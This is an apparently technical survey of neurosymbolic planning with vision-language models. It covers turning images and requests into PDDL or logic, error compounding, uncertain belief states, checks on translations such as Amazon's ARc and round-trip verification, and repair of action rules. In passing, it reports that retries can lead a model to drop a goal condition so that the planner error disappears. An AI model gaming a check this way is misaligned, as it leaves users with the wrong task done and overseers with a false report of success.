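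Every formalizer beat the direct planner, whose scores were uniformly low, on all three sets with both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B. Captions and scene graphs did better than writing the file directly, especially on the two block-stacking sets. The caption pipeline generally solved 10% to 30% more tasks than writing the file directly, but used far more tokens. Checking every possible fact did not help, and checking them one at a time was the weakest of the five formalizers.

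All the problem files had valid syntax, so the failures came from their content. The paper's precision and recall scores are for two older models, GPT-4.1 and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. These are the recall scores, pooled over all the tasks:

| Pipeline | GPT-4.1: objects | GPT-4.1: starting facts | GPT-4.1: goal | Qwen-72B: objects | Qwen-72B: starting facts | Qwen-72B: goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
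| Direct file | 69% | 46% | 67% | 44% | 21% | 42% |
| Caption | 74% | 51% | 71% | 57% | 37% | 54% |
| Scene graph | 76% | 49% | 72% | 44% | 25% | 41% |
| Check all at once | 60% | 41% | 60% | 27% | 21% | 26% |
| Check one at a time | 61% | 42% | 59% | 21% | 13% | 21% |

GPT-4.1's precision was higher than its recall throughout. It never invented an object, and 73% to 79% of its starting facts were true.

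Starting facts were clearly the weakest part, which Muyu He and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of seeing relations between objects. Missed objects probably also explain much of the weakness, because the model can state a fact about two objects only if it has listed both. If it finds 74% of the objects and its misses are independent, it can state at most 0.74² ≈ 55% of such facts, even if it judges every relation perfectly. The caption pipeline reached 51%. Missed objects would also explain why exhaustive checking didn't help. The program can only generate facts about objects the model has named, and GPT-4.1 named fewer in those two pipelines.

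The model also made different mistakes depending on the form of the intermediate step. In one block-stacking example, the caption described a stack of three blocks correctly but got another stack badly wrong. The scene graph listed every block on the table but missed many facts about which blocks were on others or had nothing on top.

Stronger models make far fewer mistakes about relations, but even they struggled with complex scenes spread over several views.

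### Did the output limit hold back the direct planner?

The researchers capped each output at 1,024 tokens, a limit they chose so that problem files wouldn't be cut short. A 12-step plan takes perhaps 200 tokens, so the cap almost certainly didn't truncate the direct planner's answers. But it left the planner little room to reason first, and the prompt left even less because it told the model to write only actions. The direct-file formalizer was free to reason before it wrote the file, and the other four pipelines had several calls. The researchers don't report a run with a higher cap or say which reasoning setting they used for GPT-5.2.

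On Merler and colleagues' block-stacking tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 11% as a direct planner when it had to answer at once, 48% when it could write out its reasoning first, and 75% when it instead answered yes-no questions for a planner. A baseline that can't reason therefore exaggerates the formalizers' lead, but in this test they still led when the baseline could reason.

The size of the token cap mattered less. Four of the five main models in *ViPlan* stayed under 1,024 tokens even when they wrote out their reasoning. The exception, Qwen3-VL-32B, sometimes repeated itself until it reached the cap. Raising its cap to 4,096 tokens on household tasks increased its success rate from 20% to 35%.

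So the direct baseline of Muyu He and colleagues was handicapped, mostly by the prompt. The "cannot plan" in their title is best read as a finding about models that answer almost immediately. We can't infer from it how a current reasoning model would do with several thousand tokens to think.

### Where direct planning wins

*ViPlan* compares the two approaches in a setting where the agent sees a new image after every action. The direct planner receives the image, the goal, a description of the available actions and a record of earlier failed actions. In the basic version, it writes a full plan, carries out the first step and then plans again.

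The grounding agent uses the vision-language model only to answer yes-no questions. It first asks about every possible fact in view and passes the answers to a classical planner. Before each action it asks whether the preconditions hold, and afterwards it asks whether the expected effects occurred. If an answer conflicts with the rules, the agent asks about the whole scene again and makes a new plan.

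Each approach won one of the two domains by a wide margin:

| Domain | Models | Tasks solved by grounding | Tasks solved by direct planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | Average of five open models | 46% | 9% |
| Block stacking | GPT-5.2 | 69% | 13% |
| Household | Average of five open models | 5% | 34% |
| Household | GPT-5.2 | 5% | 55% |

Block stacking suits the grounding agent. Every block is visible, and a block is either on another block or not. Ordinary knowledge helps little, because a red block could go anywhere. The planner needs the exact position of every block, and the stronger models answered questions about position almost perfectly. Direct planners often tried to move a block that had another on top of it, failed, and repeated the move.

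The household tasks include sorting books, packing food for work and putting away toys, and take between 4 and 15 actions. Direct planning solved 58% of the simple tasks, 27% of the medium ones and 18% of the hard ones, while grounding solved 11%, 1% and 3%. Both agents had information from the simulator about objects out of view, which the direct planner got as text and the grounding agent got as facts already filled in.

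One reason for the reversal is that a language model has already learned how household errands usually go. To test this, Merler and colleagues replaced every image with a blank one. InternVL3.5-38B, one of the five open models, still solved 24% of the household tasks by direct planning, the same as with the real images. On block stacking, its score fell from 16% to 4%. The grounding agent solved no tasks in either domain without images. The direct planner's advantage on household tasks therefore depends little on the images, though it still completes more of them. A model that has learned the routine, has a text description of what is out of view and is told when an action fails may not need a complete symbolic state.

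The other reason is that household facts are harder to judge. Even the strongest models were less than 90% accurate on `nextto`, `open` and `reachable`. People might disagree about whether a cup is "next to" a plate, but the planner needs a yes or a no. A wrong answer can also stop the agent from making progress. In one task the goal was to have two windows open. The model judged an open window to be closed, so the planner chose to open it, and the simulator rejected the action. If the model gives the same answer to the same image, the agent can repeat the rejected action forever. If the model wrongly judges that a necessary precondition doesn't hold, the planner may find no plan. Reminding the model which of its answers had led to the failure made no significant difference.

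These results seem to conflict with those of Muyu He and colleagues, whose formalizers also outperformed the direct planner on household tasks. Feedback probably explains part of the reversal, because their direct planner wrote one plan from the starting images and got no feedback on whether a step had failed. The two experiments also differ in their images, models and tasks. Merler and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier study, DKPROMPT, which reported a large advantage for the symbolic approach on five household tasks, but let only the symbolic agent replan.

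### How errors compound

If a plan depends on 20 facts and the model has an independent 0.99 probability of getting each one right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. If the probability for each fact is 0.95, that chance falls to 0.36. To get all 20 right 90% of the time, the model would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each.

The apple errand starts from five facts, and the rules determine the rest. If the robot also checks preconditions and effects as it goes, it must answer many more questions. The `take-out` action alone has four preconditions and three effects. At an average of five questions per step, a 12-step errand involves 60 questions, and a model that is 99% accurate has a 45% chance of getting at least one wrong. Checking catches a dropped apple, but it also produces false alarms. Some tasks in *ViPlan* needed up to 120 answers, and a model that is 99%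 accurate would get all 120 right only 30% of the time.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the task fail, which is often untrue. On the hardest block-stacking tasks, LLaVA-OneVision-72B answered 97% of the questions correctly but solved none of the tasks, while InternVL3.5-38B answered 98% correctly and solved 60%. A one-point difference in accuracy can't explain that gap if the errors are spread evenly, so which questions a model gets wrong must matter.

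Some errors are harmless because no action depends on the fact. The hard tasks have six blocks and four columns, which gives 84 possible facts if no object is paired with itself. Of these, 24 state which column is to the left or right of another. No action uses them, but correct answers still raise the average accuracy. In contrast, `clear`, which means that a block has nothing on top of it, determines whether the robot can move the block. It was also the hardest predicate, and some models did little better than chance on it.

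A program can work out `clear` from the `on` facts, since a block is clear when no other block is on it. This rule would fix a mistake that Muyu He and colleagues often saw, in which the model listed a block as being on the table but didn't list it as clear. The rule doesn't help if the model misses an `on` fact, because the program will then mark a covered block as clear. Designers could also retrain the perception model using the executor's final answers as feedback, but asking the model for fewer facts and computing the rest takes much less work.

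Errors can also come in clusters. Suppose glare ruins one photograph in 20, making every fact from it wrong, and the model reads the others perfectly. Each fact is right 95% of the time, and so is a whole list of 20 facts from one photograph, compared with 36% if the errors were independent. But asking again about a ruined photograph won't help, because the glare will make the new answers wrong too.

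### One best guess or several possible states

The agents described so far record each answer as a definite fact, even when the model was nearly undecided. *Robust Visual Planning under Partial Observability and Perceptual Uncertainty* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) presents a method that keeps this uncertainty and accounts for it when planning.

Their system asks the model about each possible fact and reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "true", "false" and "null", where "null" means that the image doesn't settle the question. If "null" is the most likely, the system sets the fact's probability to 0.5. Otherwise it ignores "null" and rescales the other two to sum to 1. For example, if "true" has 0.6 and "false" has 0.2, the fact's probability is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

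A second photograph updates this probability by multiplying the odds. A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. If the next photograph also gives 0.75, the odds become 9 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.9. A photograph that gives 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1, so it leaves the probability unchanged.

The system then multiplies the probabilities of individual facts to get the probability of each complete state, and discards impossible states, such as one with the apple in two places. It collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a threshold θ. A conformant planner then searches for one sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every collected state.

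Suppose 20 facts describe the kitchen. For 19 of them, the model gives the correct value a probability of 0.99. The drawer is closed, but glare makes the model give `closed(drawer)` a probability of only 0.4. An agent that commits to its best guess will assume the drawer is open, skip the opening step and fail. The best-guess state has a probability of 0.6 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.50, and the true state has a probability of 0.4 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.33. With θ = 0.8, the system keeps only these two states and looks for a plan that works whether the drawer is open or closed.

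Azran and colleagues prove that the true state is in the collection whenever the gaps between each fact's probability and its true value (1 or 0) add up to less than θ. Here the gaps add up to 0.6 + 19 × 0.01 = 0.79, just under the threshold.

Raising θ to 0.9 makes the plan safer but harder to find. The two most likely states have a combined probability of 0.83, and the next ones, each with another fact reversed, add only about 0.005 apiece, so the system needs 15 more to reach 0.9. The planner then has to find one plan that works from all 17 starting states, and there may not be one. In that case the system lowers θ until a plan exists.

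The rules have to change as well. In *ViPlan*, the robot can put an object down only if it is holding it, so no plan can include that step when the robot may be empty-handed. In the version used by Azran and colleagues, the robot can try to put an object down whenever it is near a suitable surface, and nothing happens if it isn't holding the object. Similarly, the kitchen robot would need to be able to "open" a drawer that is already open.

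Planning for several states also takes more computation. The system makes one model call for every possible fact, and these calls take up most of the running time. The time needed to choose the states and the time needed to find the plan can both grow exponentially with the number of facts. With a single best guess, the planner solves only one ordinary planning problem, so this is the better choice when the scene is clear and a failed action has minor consequences. Probabilities are more useful when replanning is slow, for example when a robot has to contact a remote computer over a poor connection.

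The probabilities themselves can mislead. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) acknowledge in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* that treating facts as independent is an approximation. Connections between facts that the system doesn't know about can enlarge the set of states it considers and make its plans overcautious. Repeated mistakes are more dangerous, because if the same glare spoils two photographs, multiplying the odds makes the system more confident in the wrong answer. Azran and colleagues prove that the system will eventually find a plan that works from the true state, but only if the model leans towards the right answer whenever it gives one. That condition fails if glare causes the model to give the wrong answer every time.

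There is still little evidence that the method works in practice. The *Bridging* paper reports that an agent in a simulated house completed more tasks with the method than with definite facts. *Robust Visual Planning* demonstrates it on two scenarios, presented as illustrations rather than a full evaluation. In one, the model mistakes a radio behind the gripper for a book in the robot's hand. If the planner treated this mistake as fact, it would send the robot to the shelf empty-handed, whereas a plan that covers both possibilities also has the robot fetch the book.

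### Facts hidden until the agent looks

If the drawer is closed again, the photographs can't show the apple, and under the earlier kitchen rules the planner finds no plan. The rules in *ViPlan* fail differently because they let the robot go straight to any object that isn't in a closed container. If the state omits the fact that a bowl is in a cabinet, the planner treats that fact as false and keeps sending the robot to a bowl it can't see.

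Merler and colleagues got around this by taking hidden facts from the simulator. They point out that an agent without this help would have to explore a lot, and that PDDL isn't easy to extend to unobserved facts. The grounding agent therefore scored its 5% on household tasks with help that a real robot wouldn't have.

A model's uncertainty isn't a reliable sign that something is hidden. Azran and colleagues note that vision-language models usually train on questions that the image can answer. When a question concerns an object outside the image, the model may not split its probability evenly between "true" and "false", so they added "null" as a third answer.

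In their other scenario, a bowl is hidden in a cabinet and the simulator provides no help. The system assigns some probability to the bowl being inside, so it plans to open the cabinet before fetching the bowl and taking it to the sink. This works wherever the bowl is, though it may mean opening a cabinet unnecessarily.

The more hiding places there are, the more possibilities a plan has to cover. If an apple is equally likely to be in any of six closed cupboards, five of them cover only 83% of the probability, so a plan that must succeed 90% of the time has to allow for all six. A person would open the cupboards one at a time and stop on finding the apple, after 3.5 cupboards on average. The system takes a new photograph after every action and replans if its beliefs have shifted enough, but the planner never chooses an action in order to gain information. Azran and colleagues leave planning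 of that kind for future work.

Alternatively, the robot can look first and plan afterwards, as Albinhassan and colleagues' agent does. The rules can then stay as they are, but the robot spends time opening things before it starts the errand.

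## Translating instructions and checking the translation

Once the robot has a symbolic state, a language model has to translate the user's request into a goal in the same vocabulary. Agents that answer logic questions or follow written policies depend on the same kind of translation.

### The first pipelines

*LLM+P* (2023) treats writing a problem file as machine translation, with PDDL as the target language. It shows a file that GPT-4 wrote from a bare request. The syntax looked correct, but GPT-4 had made up a predicate, `empty`, and left out the fact that one of the blocks was on the table.

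*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar pipeline for logic questions. The prompt explains the grammar of a formal language and gives a few example sentences paired with their formulas. The model then writes the facts, rules and question in that language. A solver derives the answer, and either a fixed rule or a language model turns it back into words. If the solver returns an error, the model receives its faulty formula, the error message and examples of common mistakes with their fixes, then tries again.

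With the models of the time, this approach scored on average 39.2% higher than asking for the answer directly and 18.4% higher than step-by-step reasoning in text. Pan and colleagues guarantee faithful reasoning only when the formulation is correct.

### Kinds of translation error

The formulation can be wrong in several ways:

| Error | Request | What the model writes | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
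| Code that does not parse | "Put a chilled apple on the table" | `(and (on apple table) (chilled apple)`, without the last bracket | Stops with an error message |
| Missing condition | "Put a chilled apple on the table and close the fridge" | `on(apple, table)` and `chilled(apple)` | Returns a plan that leaves the fridge open |
| Wrong quantifier | "Chill every apple" | "At least one apple is chilled" | Returns a plan that chills one apple |
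| Wrong goal | "Put a chilled apple on the table" | `chilled(apple)` and `inside(apple, fridge)` | Returns a plan that leaves the apple in the fridge |

A quantifier is a word like "every" or "some". When a sentence has two, the model also has to get their scope right, meaning which one depends on the other. "Put an apple on every plate" normally means that each plate gets its own apple. If the model reverses the scope, the goal requires one particular apple to be on every plate. With two plates that is impossible, so the planner reports that it found no plan.

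The planner detected the scope error only because the error produced a contradiction. An executor can report an error when a statement breaks the grammar, uses an undeclared name, or conflicts with other statements so that no solution exists. If the translated problem is wrong but still has a solution, the executor reports no error.

If the starting facts omit `hand-empty`, the planner finds no plan, which shows that something is wrong. But if the request is "chill every apple" and the starting facts omit the second apple, the planner produces a plan for the first apple and no error message. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* therefore goes too far in claiming that planners reliably expose incomplete starting facts.

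The same happens with logic solvers. Suppose an apple has to stay in the fridge for at least 40 minutes, and the model writes `t_out - t_in <= 40` instead of `>= 40`. Either condition can be met, so the solver returns "satisfiable" for both. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, call this verdict-preserving unfaithfulness. They point out that if every correct translation is paired with a wrong one that has the same verdict, a score based only on the verdict gives both the same value, so it can't tell them apart better than chance.

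### How often output that runs is right

Measuring this requires a reference translation and a way to tell whether another translation means the same thing. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) provides both for three planning domains, with 145,918 pairs of descriptions and PDDL problems.

Comparing the text of two files would reject many correct answers. If the kitchen contains only one movable item, for example, the goal `on(apple, table)` already implies `hand-empty`, so a file that lists both facts means the same as a file that lists only the first. The *Planetarium* program first adds every fact that the goal implies. It then represents each problem as a graph of objects and facts, and looks for a one-to-one renaming of objects that makes the two graphs identical. Adding the implied facts requires separate code for each domain, which is why the benchmark covers only three.

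In the 2024 test, about 70% of GPT-4o's files had a solution but described the wrong problem. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, repeated the test with newer models on 60 of the benchmark's problems, allowing up to two repairs:

| Model | Parses | Planner finds a plan | Means the right thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024 test) | 96% | 94% | 25% |
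| gpt-4.1-mini | 100% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The strongest models have nearly solved this benchmark. Opus 4.7 got 97% right before any repair. The small model gained more from an example than from repairs. One solved problem from the same domain raised its score from 27% to 42%.

*Planetarium*'s descriptions are fairly formal, though, and its domains are simple. Rosa and colleagues also tested PDDL 2.1, the version with numbers and durations. Without an example in the prompt, 98% of GPT-5.5's files passed every automatic check, but only 7% matched the reference. For Opus 4.7, 93% passed and 25% matched. This comparison is stricter than the one in *Planetarium*, since the objects, facts, goal and quantity to optimize must all match apart from names. Some mismatches are probably harmless, so the true error rate lies between the share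 of files that failed a check and the share that didn't match the reference.

*Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) suggests that many such mismatches do matter. Its tasks involve actions that can overlap, such as setting the table while the apple chills. The PDDL 2.1 files looked valid and named the right actions 99% of the time, but 94% lacked dependencies between actions and 99.5% had incomplete goals. A planner could still solve these files, but its plans might skip required actions. When the model wrote for a constraint solver instead, fewer than 6% of outputs had any errors. PDDL spreads each requirement over predicates, effects and goals, so the model has more chances to omit something.

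Translation into temporal logic, which expresses requirements like "the fridge never stays open", shows a similar gap. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) reports that 86% of its system's formulas were satisfiable but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. Training rewarded output that passed formal verification, which may have taught the system to write consistent formulas more than accurate ones.

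### Parsing, type checks and retries

A running agent has no reference translation to compare against, so it needs other checks. The fastest are a parser and a type checker, which run in a fraction of a second. They catch missing brackets, unknown predicates, and type errors such as an apple where the rule requires a container.

These checks work best when a program supplies the vocabulary. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a language model to translate an agent's instructions into Cedar, an open-source language for stating who may do what. A program derives the permitted names from the definitions of the agent's tools, so the model doesn't have to invent them. Since no parser can check whether the policy captures the intent of the instructions, a second language model then judges that.

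Each retry requires another model call, and He and Wang found that retries help most with unfamiliar languages and weak models. Retries can also lead the model to change the goal instead of correcting the translation. If a robot's fridge is locked and the planner reports that no plan exists, the model can avoid the error by deleting `chilled(apple)` from the goal.

Wrong feedback can also spoil a correct file. The repair loop of Rosa and colleagues includes a critic, a language model that compares each file with the description and lists mismatches. On three domains outside *Planetarium*, the share of gpt-4.1-mini's files that matched the reference fell from 67% before repair to 57% after. A manual audit of 24 outputs suggests that the critic's errors explain the drop. It rejected 8 of the 17 files that people considered faithful and accepted 3 of the 7 that they considered unfaithful.

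### Comparing several translations

Another option is to have several models translate the same text and check whether their translations agree. A solver can check this exactly for two formulas φ and ψ by testing whether ¬(φ ↔ ψ) is satisfiable, meaning that one formula can be true while the other is false. If it is not satisfiable, the formulas are equivalent, however differently they are written. The models need a shared vocabulary, because a solver would treat `chilled(apple)` and `cold(apple)` as unrelated.

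Suppose each of three models translates 80% of kitchen requests correctly, and the robot acts only when all three agree. If their errors are independent, all three are right 0.8³ = 51% of the time and all three are wrong 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. In the worst case, where three wrong translations always match, the robot would act on 52% of requests, and 98.5% of those would be translated correctly.

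But the same wording can mislead every model. Suppose all three misread 10% of requests in the same way. If each model is still right 80% of the time overall, it must get 8/9 of the other requests right. All three are then right on 0.9 × (8/9)³ = 63% of requests, and they agree on a wrong translation for about 10%. The robot acts on 73% of requests and is right on 86% of those, only six percentage points better than one model alone.

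*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a service Amazon sells that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. A language model first translates the policy into variables and rules. For example, one rule for a park's admission fees sets the low-season fee at 75% of the regular fee.

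At run time, three models each translate the answer into a premise and a conclusion. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor's funds are at least 50 and the conclusion `isEntryAllowed`. The solver approves the answer if the conclusion follows from the premise and the rules. The confidence in a claim is the share of translations that imply it. By default, all three translations must imply the claim, or the service reports that the translation is ambiguous.

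An and colleagues tested it on 563 question-answer pairs about policy documents, three times each. Of the resulting 1,689 decisions, 1,131 concerned valid answers and 558 concerned answers that the service should not approve:

| Agreement required | Valid answers approved | Other answers approved (false accepts) | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, no comparison | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) | 92.2% |
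| Two of three | 191 (16.9%) | 14 (2.5%) | 93.2% |
| Three of three | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) | 94.4% |

Requiring full agreement removed 63% of the false accepts, but also 47% of the correct approvals. The share of all answers the service approved fell from 20% to 11%, and precision rose by about two points. This result looks much more like the kitchen example with shared misreadings than the one with independent errors. Some false accepts may also come from the policy rules, which nobody had reviewed for this test. All three translators use the same rules, so their agreement can't reveal a mistake in the rules.

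AWS announced the service in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), but the figure above 99% in the paper is for "soundness", defined as one minus the share of all decisions that are false accepts (1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%). A service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. Accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42.4%, because ARc withheld approval from most of the valid answers.

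An and colleagues argue that this is the right tradeoff for regulated industries, where a wrong approval does more harm than a referral to a person. The chatbot can also revise its answer using the solver's feedback. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

However, the gain over a simpler method is modest. When three language models judged the answers directly and approval had to be unanimous, they approved 32.4% of the valid answers and 5.4% of the others, close to ARc with a single translation. ARc's main advantage over such judges is that it gives the rules behind its verdict or a counterexample, which someone can check.

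### Translating back into words

Agreement can also be used to check a single translation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a model formalizes a rule, translates the formula back into English, and formalizes that English again without seeing the original. A solver then compares the two formulas. If they differ, a model looks for the first step that changed the meaning, and the system repeats the process from that step.

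The test used 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of rules at first, and for 79% to 86% after up to three repairs. GPT-5.2 was poor at locating errors, nearly always attributing them to the first step. When Claude located the errors for GPT-5.2, the rates rose to 91% and 95%.

A failed comparison doesn't prove that the first formula is wrong, because either of the later steps could have introduced the difference. For example, the translation back into English sometimes restated an exception as a positive rule, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning.

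A passed comparison doesn't prove that the formula is right, either. Suppose the model drops `closed(fridge)` from the apple errand. The English version reads "Put a chilled apple on the table", the second formula matches the first, and the check passes. To estimate how often this happens, Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate model to compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. It classified about 16% of the rules that passed as changed in meaning, against 29% of those that failed. These figures are rough because that model is unreliable on legal text.

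*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds a step that can catch omissions. It breaks the policy into numbered requirements, then checks that each has at least one rule and that each rule belongs to a requirement. For the errand, the list would be "apple on table", "apple chilled" and "fridge closed", and the third would have no rule. A model then describes each rule in words without seeing the requirement, so it can't repeat the original wording. The system compares this description with the requirement.

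### Judging the translation directly

A language model can also check a translation by reading the text and the formula side by side. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested this on 2,000 long sentences, half of them paired with a formula that had one deliberate error. The best judge accepted 50% of the wrong formulas, and a majority vote of three judges accepted 73%. All three were small models from 2024, so current ones would probably do better. Round-trip checks with the same models were erratic. One accepted 78% of the wrong formulas on an easier dataset, and another rejected 99% of the correct formulas on the long sentences.

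Singh and colleagues compared several checks by measuring how often each scored a randomly chosen correct translation higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The solver returned the expected verdict for every wrong translation, so checking the verdict scored 0.50, no better than chance. Translating the formula back into words scored 0.58 on a smaller set, a vote among five samples scored 0.86, and a model trained for the task scored 0.96. They trained that model on about 3,300 formulas, using a solver to label each one as equivalent to a reference or not.

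The trained model learned to match the reference, which isn't always what a reader would understand. Singh and colleagues asked a panel of language models what the text meant in a set of disputed cases. Measured against the panel's majority view, the trained model scored 0.68 and an ordinary language-model judge scored 0.78. In a full question-answering system, most of the gain came from voting among five translations, which takes fewer resources than the trained model. Voting raised accuracy from 65.5% to 74.8%, and the trained model brought it to 76.8%.

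Checking a translation against a single reference is unreliable because sentences can be ambiguous. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. Their check therefore compares the model's formula with every reading that a hand-built grammar of English can produce. A program converts these readings into logic, and a solver tests whether the formula is equivalent to any of them. The check uses no language model to reach a verdict, and it abstains if the grammar can't handle the sentence.

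On three sets of logic problems, the system answered a question only if every sentence in it passed the check. All its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions. One failed sentence blocks a whole problem, so abstentions add up quickly. On the first set, when the system instead used the first translation that ran, it answered 76.5% of all questions correctly, and 85.2% of its answers were correct.

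Even this check accepts some formulas that people would reject. The grammar allows "Some apples are not chilled" to mean that no apple is chilled, a possible reading but hardly ever the intended one. It also doesn't recognize synonyms. Clark and Katz had to configure it for each dataset, and requests in a kitchen would be much less uniform than those datasets.

### Test cases and human review

Tests with known answers take more work because someone has to decide the right answers. For the apple errand, a person could describe three final states: a chilled apple on the table, a warm apple on the table, and a chilled apple in the fridge. The goal should be true only in the first. These tests catch both a missing `chilled(apple)` and the wrong goal from the table above, but they miss the open fridge unless someone includes a state with the fridge open. Programs that call neural models need a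 different kind of test that varies the input.

In ARc, the solver can generate test scenarios from the policy rules, and a person then judges whether each outcome matches the intended policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* compares its rules with a language model's reading of the policy on recorded runs of the agent. This takes less work, but the test will pass if the model misreads the policy the same way when writing the rules and when checking them.

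Human review takes the most work of any check, but only it can settle what an ambiguous text should mean. An and colleagues spent several hours reviewing the formal version of an airline's refund policy. One rule denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while another granted them to passengers who were denied boarding. The solver flagged the contradiction, and a reviewer could then add the exception. On 62 test questions, about a third of them new to the reviewers, correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and false accepts fell from two to none.

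Reviewers make mistakes too, especially when there is a lot to read, and one 274-page document became 1,467 rules. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studied how well people review changes to rules about access to cloud services. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers were 39% accurate with the rules alone and 93% accurate with a readable summary of what the rules allow. The tool that produces the summary computes the exact set of permitted requests and uses a language model only to simplify the description. Explanations written by language models alone were fluent but not precise enough.

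A single review at a company can serve thousands of questions, but a household errand happens once. The program can instead use a fixed template to turn the errand's goal back into words and ask the user to confirm it. The user can answer "Apple on table, apple chilled. Anything else?" in a few seconds, and someone who also wanted the fridge closed has a chance to notice that the goal omits this.

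## Writing or learning the rules of action

Besides the state and the goal, the planner needs the rules in the domain file. A photograph can show that the fridge is closed, but not what happens when a robot pushes an apple against the door. A person has to supply that knowledge, or the system has to learn it from attempts, including failed ones. Bercher (2025), in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, calls the work tedious and error-prone even for planning experts. Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, think this difficulty explains why automated planning is still rare outside academia, since whoever writes the rules must know both planning and the subject. A wrong rule can also affect every errand in the kitchen, while a wrong starting fact spoils only one.

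Suppose the designer leaves one line out of the rule for putting things away:

```
(:action put-in
  :parameters (?o - item ?c - container)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?c)
                     (holding ?o))
  :effect (and (inside ?o ?c)
               (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?o))))
```

The missing line is `(open ?c)`. The file still parses, and the planner still finds a plan for the chilled apple. This plan has ten actions instead of the correct plan's twelve, because the robot no longer has to open the fridge before putting the apple in or close it before chilling. Every step is valid under the rules as written, but at the fifth step the robot pushes the apple into a closed door.

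A planner that looks for the shortest plan will always choose the faulty one. An unnecessary precondition instead rules out valid plans. If the rule for taking things out required the item not to be chilled, the robot could never retrieve the apple. The planner would report that no plan exists, so the error would at least show up before the robot moved.

### Repairing rules that an expert wrote

Lin and colleagues built a tool that corrects a domain file from examples. Its input includes plans that work in reality and plans that the rules allow but that fail, along with the action at which each failed plan goes wrong. The tool searches for the smallest set of changes that fits all the examples, where each change adds or removes one predicate in one action's preconditions or effects.

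In the kitchen, the ten-step plan failed at `put-in`, when the fridge was closed and the robot was holding the warm apple. Adding any one of `open(?c)`, `hand-empty`, `chilled(?o)` or `inside(?o, ?c)` as a precondition would therefore block the plan. In the twelve-step plan, supplied as a working example, only `open(?c)` of these four is true when the robot puts the apple in, so that is the precondition to add.

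Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so the search can become very slow in the worst case. In tests on competition domains with random errors, the tool usually found successful repairs in reasonable time. It also recovered every flaw that Lin and colleagues planted in two domains modelled on robot problems. However, it can only use existing predicates, so if the fridge has a child lock and no predicate describes locks, no repair will capture the real reason for a failure.

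### Drafting rules from text

A language model can write the first draft of the rules. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) grades drafted actions by whether they parse, whether they fit the rest of the domain file, and whether they are equivalent to a reference. The faulty `put-in` rule would pass the first two tests. A new kitchen has no reference for the third, so the fault has to be found another way.

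VLMFP, which Hao presented in October 2025, uses a second neural model for this. One vision-language model, SimVLM, predicts what actions will do in a pictured scene. Another, GenVLM (GPT-4o in the tests), writes the PDDL. They start from a written description of the rules and one image, and work as follows:

1. SimVLM describes where everything is in the image. GenVLM uses this to write a domain file and a problem file.
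2. A program checks that the files parse and fit together, and GenVLM rewrites them if they don't.
3. The system generates random action sequences. It gives SimVLM the sequences that the PDDL rules allow, and tests against the PDDL rules the sequences that SimVLM considers possible.
4. GenVLM receives a description of the mismatches and revises the files. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the two sides agree and the planner finds a plan.

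The agreement score is the harmonic mean of two shares, 2 / (1/a + 1/b), where a is the share of SimVLM's sequences that the PDDL rules allow and b is the share of the PDDL sequences that SimVLM classifies as possible. With the faulty `put-in` rule, the PDDL rules still allow every sequence that works in the kitchen, so a = 1. If only 60% of the sequences they allow work in the kitchen, b = 0.6 and the score is 0.75. Measuring a alone would not have revealed the fault.

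Hao tested VLMFP on six grid-world games. For each game, the system wrote a domain file from a single instance, then problem files for 100 new instances. Hao repeated this from 15 different starting instances. "New look" in the table means the rules were the same but the artwork was new to SimVLM.

| Game | VLMFP | VLMFP, new look | No revision | No revision, new look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 95.2% | 81.1% | 88.1% | 77.1% |
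| Maze | 88.7% | 82.8% | 87.5% | 74.9% |
| Sokoban | 55.8% | 25.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Package | 75.2% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Printer | 58.7% | 61.0% | 7.2% | 22.1% |
| Overcooked | 46.2% | 21.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Average | 70.0% | 54.1% | 30.7% | 32.3% |

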